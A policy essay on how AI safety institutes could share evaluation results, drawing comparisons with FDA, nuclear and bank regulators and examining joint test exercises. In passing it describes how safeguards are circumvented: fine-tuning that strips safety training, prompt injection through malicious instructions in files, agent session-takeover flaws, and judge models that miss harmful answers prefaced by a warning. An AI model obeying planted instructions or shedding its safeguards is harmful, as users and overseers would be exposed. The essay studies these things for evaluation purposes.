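An inspection report can reveal how a company makes its product, which is often a trade secret. The FDA generally needs the company's written authorization before it shares secrets about manufacturing methods with foreign governments (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015). At one time FDA staff sought this consent case by case, but The Tan Sheet's *FDA May Seek Industry's Blanket Consent For Trade Secret Info Release* reported that the agency was looking for alternatives.

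In 2012 Congress gave the FDA a way to share such secrets without the company's consent. The provision is in section 379 of *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, and it sets several conditions:

- The FDA commissioner must personally certify that the foreign government has the authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets.

- The foreign government must promise in writing to keep the information confidential, unless the company agrees to its release or the United States declares a relevant public health emergency.

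- For inspection reports, the FDA must have reason to believe that the foreign government could obtain the information under its own powers, and the recipient may use it only for civil regulation.

Once a government has the certificate and the written agreement, the FDA can also send it other secret information if a drug has a reasonable probability of seriously harming people. Under the same section, the FDA does not have to release a foreign regulator's confidential inspection report to members of the public who request it, at least for a period that the two agencies agree on.

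These conditions apply to each recipient separately. When the FDA and the EMA announced in August 2017 that they would share trade secrets, the FDA still needed an agreement with each EU country before sending it unredacted reports (Brennan, 2017, *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*). The European side's written commitment, published by the FDA, bars the EMA from passing an FDA trade secret to a national regulator that has no such arrangement with the FDA. The European side also warns in the document that a public leak "could seriously jeopardize" further cooperation.

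The International Banking Act similarly allows American bank supervisors to give examination findings to foreign supervisors that agree to keep them confidential. A bank cannot veto this, just as a drug company cannot veto the FDA's exchange with a certified government.

### What an AI developer's agreement allows

AI institutes are in roughly the same position as the FDA when it needed each company's permission to share its information. In August 2024 the US center signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The government's announcement described the purpose of the agreements but did not include their text. It said that the center would give the companies feedback "in close collaboration with" the UK institute. The developers had therefore accepted some sharing with Britain, but the announcement did not mention the rest of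 the network.

The US center's staff can share little of a company's information without the company's consent. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless another law authorizes it. The FDA has legal authority to share trade secrets abroad, but the center has no similar authority.

The British government has published more about its agreements. Its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is voluntary and not legally binding, and mentions sharing technical information with the UK institute only in general terms. Canada's institute has a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

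The UK institute has sometimes withheld even the names of models that were already public. In May 2024 it published results for five models, identifying them only by color. The results showed that leading models could answer difficult questions in chemistry and biology, and that users could easily get around their safeguards. But an official in Canada or Kenya could not have used the results to decide whether to buy a particular model.

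The institutes have good reason to be careful about sharing information. Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that a company that loses trust in an institute may stop giving it information. An institute without legal powers may not know what to ask for. A drug company has to let inspectors in even if it dislikes the FDA's exchange with Europe, but an AI developer can end its cooperation, and the UK institute had its access interrupted in 2026. The institute therefore has to consider whether each exchange with a foreign partner could jeopardize its next chance to test a model.

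The EU is again the exception, because Article 78 of the AI Act lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. This closely resembles the American provision on drug secrets. But the article refers to "regulatory authorities", and the UK institute and the US center are not regulators. A generous reading might include them, though a company that wanted to block the exchange could easily cite that wording.

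Time alone will not remove this difference, but a short statute could. Congress solved the FDA's problem with a few paragraphs in a larger drug law. A similar provision for the US center could name the foreign bodies that may receive confidential test results and set penalties for leaks. It would work best if the center also had a legal right to the information, because developers could otherwise respond by giving the center less.

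### The two joint tests of 2024

The best example of reciprocity between AI institutes comes from late 2024. That April, the British and American governments had signed a memorandum on developing tests together. Their institutes then examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and o1 from OpenAI before their release, and published reports in November and December.

Staff at the two institutes planned the work together but ran separate tests, which covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They gave their findings to the developer before release. In the US center's test, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. In the Anthropic test, the institutes also tried to get around the model's safeguards and often succeeded.

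As in the FDA's cooperation with its European partners, each side had something to offer. The United States had most of the developers and, through the Commerce Department, a close relationship with them. Britain had more money and a larger technical staff. Unlike the FDA and its partners, however, neither institute used the other's work in place of its own. This was probably sensible, because in a young field two separate tests may be worth more than the time saved by running one. Thurnherr warns against a research "monoculture", in which nobody checks a method because everybody has borrowed it.

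The report on Claude appeared just before the AI network's first meeting, held in San Francisco the same week. Two members were reporting on access that developers had given them privately, but at the meeting the network's members presented a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download.

The British and American institutes kept cooperating after 2024. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described working with them to find weaknesses in their safeguards and products. OpenAI said that the US center had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. The company fixed the flaws within a day. These accounts came from the developers, which chose what to disclose.

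It has since become harder to follow what the institutes share. Now that the US center no longer publishes its research, its partners may be learning things the public cannot see. The joint reports of 2024 are still good evidence that two governments can test an unreleased model together when the developer agrees, but they are weak evidence about the other eight members, which did not take part.

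### Most of the developers are in one country

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are all American. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, whose models have generally trailed the American leaders. Several South Korean and Japanese companies train their own large models, and Singapore has paid for a family of models in Southeast Asian languages. Australia and Kenya have no developer near the frontier. China has many strong developers but is not a member of the network.

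Access to models follows much the same pattern. Only the British and American bodies have a substantial public record of testing unreleased models from leading developers. The EU's AI Office can now demand access. Japan's institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, but that doesn't show it has tested a model before release. The remaining institutes mostly work with models that anyone can buy or download. This limits what they can tell the US center, which can run the same models itself.

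The ICH began with a much better balance between its members. Regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan met in Brussels in April 1990 to establish it. Each region had large drug companies that wanted to sell in the other two, where regulators controlled access to the market. American and Japanese companies each saved money when the other country's regulator accepted a common rule on laboratory tests. Together, the three regions accounted for most of the world's drug sales, so their agreement was valuable even before smaller countries joined.

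The AI network began with ten members, but most of the developers were in the United States. The United States can offer the other members early knowledge of models that will affect their citizens. It is less clear what Kenya or Australia can offer in return that the United States could not easily get without them.

A country does not always need a large industry to reciprocate. According to the EMA, the first EU inspectorates that the FDA recognized, in November 2017, included Malta's as well as those of France and Italy. Malta has only about half a million people, but it has drug factories on its territory that its inspectors can visit cheaply, and that is enough to give its regulator something to exchange. An AI model has no equivalent of a factory in each country where people use it. A Maltese AI institute could test the service that Maltese people use, but the model would probably be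 running on a company's servers outside Malta.

Institutes without frontier developers can still contribute. They can write tests in languages that American staff don't speak, and the network's joint exercises have included several of these. They may notice local kinds of fraud or abuse that a tester in Washington would miss. The EU can offer legal powers and access to a large market. Members can also share testing tools. The UK institute publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free of charge, and any other member can use it. These contributions could support a worthwhile scientific network, but they give American officials less reason to share early results than a drug regulator has to share an inspection report, because the Americans would get nothing similar in return.

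### Money and staff

A regulator also needs enough people to produce something worth exchanging. Before the EU or the FDA recognizes a foreign inspectorate, it checks that the inspectorate "has and uses sufficient resources", according to the agreement in the Official Journal of the European Union. Other criteria include legal authority to inspect and the tools to protect the public from poor-quality drugs.

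ABC News reported in November 2026 that the US center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. The UK budget is therefore around $80 million a year. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff at the US center and listed the UK's funding as £100 million until 2030, an amount the UK institute would spend in less than two years at its current rate. They also listed C$50 million for Canada, €46.5 million to set up the EU's AI Office and $37 million to set up Singapore's center. These sums cover different periods, so they are more useful for showing the bodies' rough scale than for ranking them.

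| Body | Approximate yearly budget | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| US center | $10 million | Congress |
| UK institute | $80 million | UK government |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $940 million in 2024 | Almost entirely fees from the companies it regulates |
| Food and Drug Administration | $7 billion in 2024 | Slightly more than half from Congress, the rest from company fees |

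The commission had about 2,800 employees in 2024, and the FDA had more than 18,000 before it laid off thousands in 2025. These figures overstate the gap with the AI institutes, because the FDA also regulates food, medical devices and tobacco, and monitors thousands of drug factories, while the US center deals with a handful of leading developers. An institute with $80 million can probably test most important models, at least for a few major risks. With $10 million, the US center has to be very selective, especially because skilled AI researchers can earn far more at the companies they would be testing.

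Company fees make it easier to fund a regulator as its workload grows. In fiscal year 2026, the FDA charged about $4.7 million for a new drug application with clinical data. Two such applications bring in almost as much as the US center gets in a year. Companies pay the fee because they cannot sell the drug without approval. Critics have long argued that the fees make the FDA too concerned with what companies want, especially speed.

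AI developers have no comparable reason to pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an opt-in fee to fund accredited private auditors. A federal clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each developer, so companies could not pick a friendly one. This deals well with conflicts of interest, but a developer that expects a bad result could decline to join. Congress could make the fee compulsory or give the US center more money. The second option needs no new powers, so funding is one of the easier differences to remove.

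### The Canadian case for openness

In July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a member of the network, published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which starts from a preference for as much transparency as possible. It recommends that evaluators explain why and how they ran a test, state which model version and settings they used, and report statistical uncertainty. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for example, its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be any better.

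Evaluators should also disclose their relationship with the developer. This rule is demanding for institutes that depend on developers for access, and it would apply to the Canadian institute if it tested a model from Cohere.

The Canadian institute recommends withholding three kinds of material from the public: test questions that contain detailed information about weapons or cyberattacks, successful methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and ordinary test questions. Criminals could use the methods as instructions, and published questions can lose their value because developers may train new models on them, on purpose or by accident. An evaluator that withholds material should describe how it built and checked that material, perhaps with a few artificial examples.

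Governments can still share much of this with each other. The paper distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies and developers, and it gives the AI network's members as examples of bodies that could receive results on how to defeat safeguards. It also suggests they are well placed to keep secret test sets. Even a member without a frontier developer could then offer something others want, such as a private set of questions in Swahili that no model has been trained on.

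Thurnherr is more cautious about what the British and American institutes should share with the whole network. The table compares her advice with the Canadian paper's.

| Information | Thurnherr | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards and software | Share by default | Explain methods as fully as is safe |
| Detailed methods for testing dangerous abilities | Decide case by case | Withhold hazardous parts from the public; share them with trusted bodies under controls |
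| Results after a model's release | Decide case by case | Publish them with settings, uncertainty and limits |
| Results before a model's release | Do not share by default | No specific rule |
| Access to an unreleased model | Do not share by default | No specific rule |

Under the Canadian approach, members could still exchange plenty about how to test, and they could compare results on public models in enough detail to find one another's mistakes. Hazardous details are manageable if the recipients can protect them. Commercial secrecy is a bigger obstacle, which the Canadian paper barely addresses. Before a release, a government would most want to know what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. Thurnherr says the British and American institutes should not share that information by default, because a leak could help the developer's competitors or a rival state.

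The drug agreement exists to share this same information. The FDA wants an unredacted report on a named factory so that it can cancel its own trip there, and general advice on how to inspect factories would not let it do that. For AI, the easiest exchange to permit is closer to the general advice.

Thurnherr allows for sharing sensitive results with individual allies. The older networks have done something somewhat similar. The FDA made its confidentiality arrangements one regulator at a time and took years to cover the EU. The AI institutes could do the same, starting with the pairs that trust each other most. But the FDA first certifies that a recipient can keep information confidential, and the AI network has published no comparable procedure. Until it does, the most sensitive exchanges will probably stay between governments that already share intelligence, such as Britain and the United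 States.

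## Does the thing being tested stay the same long enough to be judged?

Even if the British and American institutes shared every test result with the rest of the AI network, a result would help a partner only while it still described a model that people were using. Drug and nuclear regulators seldom worry about this. The FDA approves a tablet on the basis of patient trials, often done years earlier, and the approval stays useful because every new batch contains the same substance. A regulator in another country can read the trial results five years later and still learn about the drug on sale there.

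### A tablet and a reactor

The FDA takes 60 days to check that a new drug application is complete. It then aims to decide within ten months for standard applications and six months for priority ones. In fiscal year 2024, the agency met the ten-month target in 27 of the 29 cases that had come due, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*.

Approved drugs do change when companies move production to another factory, replace machines or switch to a new bottle. In the same year, companies filed about 3,200 manufacturing changes with the FDA, roughly 25 for every original application. The agency sorts changes by how much harm they could do, under the US federal regulation *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR). A company that wants to sterilize a drug in a new way must wait for approval, and the FDA aims to answer within four months. For most moderate changes, the company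 notifies the FDA 30 days before it sells the altered product and can go ahead if the agency doesn't object. It can report minor changes in an annual report. A company that wants to sell a different active ingredient has to submit a new application, so the drug that doctors prescribe stays the same through all these changes.

Reactors take longer to review and last longer. Before the NRC certifies a reactor design, it has to reach "a final conclusion on all safety questions associated with the design", according to the eCFR. The NRC accepted the first application from NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, in March 2017 and certified the design in January 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Uprated NuScale SMR design gets US approval*. The technical review alone took more than three and a half years, Utility Dive reported. The NRC reviewed a more powerful version in under two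 years, between July 2023 and May 2025, partly because it could build on the earlier work.

That effort is worthwhile because companies can reuse a certified design. NRC's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* extended the life of a certification from 15 years to 40. The certification of the AP1000, a large reactor made by Westinghouse, now runs until 2046, according to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse welcomes NRC's licensing extension*. Two AP1000 units in Georgia began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, using a design the NRC first certified in 2006. China runs four more. Regulators from the United States, China, Britain and other countries compared their reviews of the AP1000 in a joint working group, which made sense because they were all assessing nearly the same reactor.

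Nuclear and drug regulators are both speeding up their reviews. Many contested licensing hearings at the NRC used to take years, and the agency now aims to finish most of them in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In 2025 the FDA started a program that aims to review a few high-priority drugs in one or two months, which is not much longer than some governments get to evaluate a new AI model. Review length is therefore a smaller difference between these regulators and AI evaluators than it seems, but a drug that the FDA reviews in two months will still be the same drug in ten years.

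### The model and the system around it

An AI model is a large file of learned numbers, but people use it as part of a bigger product. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a paper by Singapore's AI safety institute, treats the model as the engine and the system as the whole product. The same weakness can take a different form in each. A model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy. An agent with access to the payment system might pay the wrong refund.

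Every part of such a system can change after a test, often without any announcement:

- **Instructions.** A developer gives its model standing instructions that users normally don't see. In May 2025 somebody at xAI changed those of its chatbot, Grok, without authorization. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, although nobody had retrained the model.

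- **Tools.** A company can connect a model to email, a web browser or a bank account. A test of the model without these connections shows little about what it would do with them.

- **Safeguards.** Developers add and adjust filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI's quick repair of the flaws that the US center found in ChatGPT agent made that finding out of date almost at once, which was a good outcome, of course.

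- **Computing per answer.** Google's Gemini 4 Neon has four settings for how much it reasons before it answers, and Google had introduced the highest of them only days earlier, with another model. A developer can add a setting like this after a test or make a different one the default.

- **The model itself.** In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users excessively. The company began to withdraw it three days later. The name of the model had not changed.

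Dated versions solve part of the problem. Many developers sell businesses access to a version that stays fixed until the developer retires it, so a tester can report exactly which one it examined. Developers usually make no such promise for apps aimed at the general public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that even with a fixed model, results may depend substantially on how the system is configured and how the test is set up, particularly when the model has tools and memory and works on long tasks.

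It seems to follow that institutes should test finished systems, and Singapore AISI argues for more of this. Testers should use the product as its users do, with the same tools, filters and stored history. Singapore has tried this in a pilot that matched 17 organizations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, much of the existing work had focused on models instead of complete applications.

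However, a more realistic test is harder for another country to use. Singapore AISI acknowledges that system results are difficult to compare across deployments and that evaluators still need shared reporting standards. A result about a model applies loosely to thousands of products, while a result about one hospital's chatbot applies closely to that chatbot, but only until the hospital connects it to a new database. Drug regulators don't face this trade-off, because a tablet tested in Ireland is the same product when a patient takes it in Ohio.

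### Versions that nobody controls

Developers and their customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model legal vocabulary or a company's style, but it can also remove safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened the safeguards, though less. Results from testing the original model's safeguards would not have applied to either fine-tuned version.

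OpenAI could at least monitor its service and refuse suspicious requests. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, has no such control. The AI network's first joint test was of an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain a copy and pass it on, and Meta cannot recall the copies. The EU's AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model, but that would not delete the files people already have.

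The original file of an open-weight model never changes, so institutes in Kenya and Canada can check that they have exactly the same model and can run the same test years later. With a closed model, a foreign institute has to trust the developer that nothing has changed, and it can no longer run checks once the developer retires the model. Open-weight models therefore work well for scientific cooperation but badly for regulation, because a regulator needs someone to be responsible for the version in use.

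### Four models in seven weeks

Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November, as Constantin reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026). The releases were 16 days apart on average. At this pace, a full 30-day review under the voluntary American framework would span about two releases. But the releases were unevenly spaced, so a 30-day review that began on 1 October would have ended before the next model appeared, while one that began on 20 October would have overlapped with three releases.

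The four models belong to one family and differ in price and speed; they are not four generations of technology. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, scored Neon only one point higher than Carbon on its overall index (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Still, related models differ less predictably than the several strengths of one tablet that a drug regulator might compare them to. A doctor can predict roughly what a double dose will do, but nobody can predict as well how two related models will differ on a particular task. Neon also produces text about twice as fast as Carbon and costs about 17% less per task. If both could help someone break into computer networks, Neon would allow more attempts, even if the two were equally skilled.

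Officials might not have to review all four, since a smaller model could fall below the framework's threshold for hacking ability. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, foreign institutes would start their own tests even later.

### What a partner receives

If an institute had finished testing Argon on the day of its release and sent its report to a partner within 30 days, the deadline for inspection reports in the drug agreement between the United States and the European Union, the partner would have received it by 30 October. That was 19 days before Google replaced Argon with Neon in the Gemini app on 18 November. If the institute had instead started a 30-day test on the day of release, the report would have arrived at the end of November, after the replacement.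 Businesses with products built on Argon may well have kept using it for longer, and the report would still have been useful to them.

Published reports can take much longer. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which the UK institute published in April 2026, describes tests on a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and reports initial evidence that the model did not tend to sabotage safety research. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 five months earlier, and by November 2026 testing firms were comparing Opus 5.5 with its rivals. Other governments may have seen the findings sooner through private channels, but they would still have had to ask whether the preview matched the released version, since a developer can keep adjusting a model until release.

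An old report keeps some of its value, but evidence that a model is dangerous stays useful longer than evidence that it is safe. If Argon can help someone build a dangerous virus, its successors probably can too, unless Google deliberately removes the ability. If Argon cannot, that is weak evidence about a stronger model released two months later. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI institutes to recognize each other's results as drug regulators do, because a drug regulator mostly relies on a foreign inspection report for reassurance that a factory is sound and needs no further visit.

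Testing methods stay useful longest, because a partner that receives the test itself can run it on next month's model. According to UK AISI, the UK institute, the AI network's joint exercise on agents focused on methodological problems rather than results because agent testing was still so new. To run a shared test, however, a partner needs its own staff, computing power and access to the model, which are the resources that mutual recognition saves drug regulators.

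### Regulators that already deal with change

Banks are the best example of regulators judging something that keeps changing. A bank's loans and deposits change every day, so nobody expects last year's examination to describe today's balance sheet. American banks file detailed financial reports every quarter, and the largest also have resident examiners. The minimum capital ratio applies to whatever the bank owns at the time. Examiners also judge how the bank is run, including who approves risky loans and whether anyone checks them. These arrangements change more slowly than the balance sheet.

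Bank supervision can judge a bank that keeps changing, but it requires permanent access, the power to act between examinations and a measure that keeps its meaning as the bank changes. A similar system could cover a developer's next model. METR's staff at Anthropic already have access that continues from one model to the next, though only by invitation, and the European Commission has legal powers to act after a release. The measure is the weakest part, since AI has nothing as settled as a capital ratio. An institute could still examine how a developer decides what to test, who can stop a release and how quickly it responds to misuse. These findings would also apply to the next model, although a careful company can still build a dangerous model.

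Medical software offers a more limited solution. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. A company whose software looks for tumors in scans might plan to retrain it with images from new types of scanner. In the plan, the company describes the changes, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Drug manufacturers can use a similar method for changes at their factories. Under the drug-change rule in the eCFR, if the FDA approves a protocol for testing a type of change in advance, it may let the company report that type of change in a less demanding way.

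A change plan works only if the company knows what it will change, the product has a defined use, and there is a test that the new version can pass or fail. A new frontier model usually doesn't meet the first two conditions, because its developer hopes for abilities it cannot list in advance and customers will use the model for almost anything. Smaller updates could qualify, such as a new filter or a cheaper version of an existing model. The developer and an institute could agree on a fixed set of tests, minimum scores and the results that would require a full review. Singapore AISI already recommends something close to this: that evaluators prepare test sets for repeated use and decide in advance what should prompt a reassessment. American, Canadian and British device regulators set an international precedent in 2023 by publishing joint principles for change plans. The AI network could write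 something similar, though most of its members could only ask developers to follow it.

Flu vaccines change more than most drugs. The World Health Organization recommends virus strains twice a year, once for each hemisphere, and manufacturers update their vaccines to match. In the United States, a company files a supplement to its existing license and does not have to repeat the large clinical trials. In September 2009, the FDA used this route even for vaccines against the new pandemic strain of swine flu. Regulators accept this route because the company grows, inactivates and purifies the new virus the same way as the old one, and because decades of experience suggest that the vaccine's safety will hardly change. The vaccine's effectiveness is less predictable. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that flu vaccines were 60% effective in the 2010–11 season and 19% effective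 in 2014–15.

The case for the shortcut is much weaker for a frontier model's successor. Developers change the training process, often to make the model capable of something new, and they have only a few years of experience with how such changes turn out. The case is stronger for a minor revision made with an established process. Even then, the flu example suggests that an institute should rely on the old results for only some of its questions and run tests again for the rest.

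The NRC took another approach in October 2026. It will let companies applying to build commercial reactors reuse evidence from government demonstration reactors if they identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). AI developers could provide a similar list with every model to help institutes decide what to test first. This would work well for changes to tools or safeguards, whose effects an engineer can often trace. A developer could also report that it had used more computing power or different training data, but it could not reliably predict from this what the new model would be able to do.

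Of these methods, bank supervision therefore fits the next frontier model best, and it has its own form of international cooperation. When a large bank operates in several countries, its supervisors form a "college" that meets regularly and stays in contact between meetings. The supervisor in the bank's home country leads the college and tells the others about important developments. AI institutes could form a similar group for each major developer and share findings as they came in. The United States would need to lead most of these groups, but the US center currently lacks the budget to supervise several developers continuously and has no duty to tell foreign partners what it learns.

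## Do two testers examining the same model get the same answer?

Supervisors in a bank's supervisory college can compare findings because they measure the bank in roughly the same way. A similar group of AI institutes would need reproducible results, so that each member could tell whether a partner's score meant the same as its own.

### Generic pills and bank loans

Drug regulators have an unusually clear example of an agreed measure. A company that wants to sell a generic version of a pill usually doesn't repeat the original trials on patients. It shows instead that the generic delivers about as much of the drug into the blood, about as fast. Typically a few dozen healthy volunteers take both products on separate occasions, and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood over the following hours. The company then compares the generic with the original on total exposure and on peak concentration.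 For each comparison it calculates a 90% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation, and the whole interval must lie between 80% and 125% of the original. (The limits look lopsided, but 125% is 1 divided by 80%, so the rule treats a generic that is too strong like one that is too weak.)

Suppose 24 volunteers take both pills, and average exposure from the generic is 95% of the original. If each person's blood levels vary by about 20% between occasions, the interval runs from about 86% to 105% and the generic passes. If they vary by about 40%, the same average gives an interval from 78% to 115%, and the generic fails. Repeating the study with 48 volunteers would narrow the interval to between 83% and 108%, and the generic would pass. The result therefore depends on the precision of the study as well as the pill, and a company that measures imprecisely is more likely to fail.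 In practice, FDA scientists who reviewed 2,070 such studies found that generics differed from the originals by less than 4% on average in total exposure.

Regulators chose these limits by judgment, and they use tighter ones for drugs whose safe and harmful doses are close together. But American, European and Japanese regulators all use 80–125% for most pills, and in 2024 the ICH adopted a common guideline on how to run the studies. Laboratories in Tokyo and Toronto know what to measure, how to calculate the result, how much uncertainty is allowed and what the company may do if its drug passes.

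Finance is less settled. In a study published in 2013, the Basel Committee gave 32 large banks the same hypothetical portfolios of loans to governments, companies and other banks. Each bank used its own models to calculate risk weights, which determine how much a loan counts in the capital ratio. A bank with $100 million of capital and $1 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10%. If its models assign higher risk weights to the same loans, raising risk-weighted assets to $1.25 billion, the ratio falls to 8%. The Committee found that, at the extremes, differences between banks' models could move a 10% ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction. For 22 of the 32 banks, the effect was less than one point.

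Two points is a lot when one of the legal minimums is 4.5%. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. The Committee later set a floor, so that a bank's own models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. By then, bank supervisors had cooperated for decades using a measure that produced different results at different banks. AI institutes don't need perfect agreement either, but they need to know how much their results are likely to differ.

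### A math test in three countries

The AI network's first joint test was a small one. In October and November 2024 the US center, the UK institute and Singapore's institute each ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on two old public tests, one of grade-school math problems and one of reading comprehension. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these results:

| Institute | Math problems solved | Reading score out of 100 | Instructions for the reading test |
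|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% at first, 96.2% after corrections | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic, with no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

On the math test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points lower, a gap far too large to be chance on a test with more than 1,300 problems. The teams shared their code, read the model's responses together, and found that their software extracted final answers differently and set different limits on response length. After corrections, the American and Singaporean scores were 0.2 points apart.

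The model had not caused this difference, but an official who saw only the first two numbers might have thought that Singapore had tested a weaker version. It is encouraging that three teams meeting weekly found the problem within two months. They also had an advantage that institutes rarely have with a new model, because they could all download Llama and look at each other's code and logs.

The US and British testers deliberately ran the reading test differently. The US center spent extra time on its instructions and asked the model to reason before answering, and the model scored more than nine points higher than in the British test. Neither score is wrong, because the American approach comes closer to what a skilled user could get out of the model and the British one to what a casual user would get.

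Only the US center ran a third test, of knowledge in 14 languages, so there was no other result to compare. The American and British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn were "separate but complementary," according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), so they also could not show whether the two institutes would have agreed.

### Who decides whether an answer is safe?

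*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes the second exercise, from February 2025. Singapore's institute ran two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on prompts in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered five kinds of harm, such as violent crime and the disclosure of private information. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, then reviewed the responses in their own languages. The UK institute led separate tests of hacking ability. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, lists a set of hacking puzzles called Cybench for these tests.

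There are countless ways to give harmful advice or decline to give it, so software can't check these responses the way it checks the answer to a math problem. The institutes instead had a third AI model judge the responses and then had people check its verdicts. People and the judge disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful details.

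The Japanese team's figures show that an overall rate of disagreement can hide how many unacceptable responses the judge misses. For one of the two models, people found 81 unacceptable responses out of 400, and the judge caught 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It never rejected a response that people accepted. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have reported that 90% of the first model's responses were acceptable, while one that relied on people would have reported 80%. Both would have ranked the two models in the same order, much as the banks in the Basel study agreed about which borrowers were riskier.

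Human reviewers were not a consistent standard either. Some languages had only one reviewer, and reviewers could see the judge's verdict before giving their own. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they read a response again. English and French reviewers reached different verdicts on similar answers about how to disable copyright protection. Grading can also depend on national law. A Canadian reviewer pointed out that the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada, so a request for the poem no longer tested whether the model would help someone break the law. But grading explains only part of the difference between languages. When a model got different verdicts in English and another language, the responses themselves differed in more than 80% of cases.

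Japan and Australia came closest to testing reproducibility directly. They reran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. However, the exercise's main findings concern languages and judges, not how closely these reruns matched Singapore's results. Singapore also repeated its English test three times and its Japanese test twice, and considered the results consistent enough to use single runs for the analysis.

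### When the model uses tools

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the network's largest. It tested agents, AI systems that use tools and take many steps to finish a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as a messaging program. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others gave the model an innocent job that required reading a file with a malicious instruction in it. On average, the larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the smaller one in about 23%.

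Grading was harder than in the second exercise. This time the institutes used two judge models and kept their verdicts off the human reviewers' main sheet. One model disagreed with the reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest mostly in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Reviewers also disagreed with each other about the tasks. An agent that sends a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name could be judged to have leaked sensitive information or to have done its job, and two institutes that judge it differently will report different scores for the same behavior.

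Two teams can report different scores for the same run. In the appendices, the Canadian team gives the larger model's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and the French team gives it as 60%. Reviewers could mark a task as impossible to assess, and the teams may have differed on whether to count such tasks when calculating the percentage.

The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia's institute ran the part on hacking. They gave two open models, E and F, 40 professional-level puzzles from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode, with ten attempts at each puzzle. All three started with the same settings, then each changed some. The exercise therefore shows more about how settings affect a score than about whether the three get the same score.

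Changes to the instructions and tools had no significant effect on the models' success rates. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), helped very little. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, mattered for one model. Seah and colleagues report in their results that Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F was unaffected, but their list of key findings swaps the two. This is probably a slip, since the detailed figures show Model E's average score on the Intercode puzzles falling by 39% between the lowest and highest temperature. An institute that read only the key findings would adjust the wrong model.

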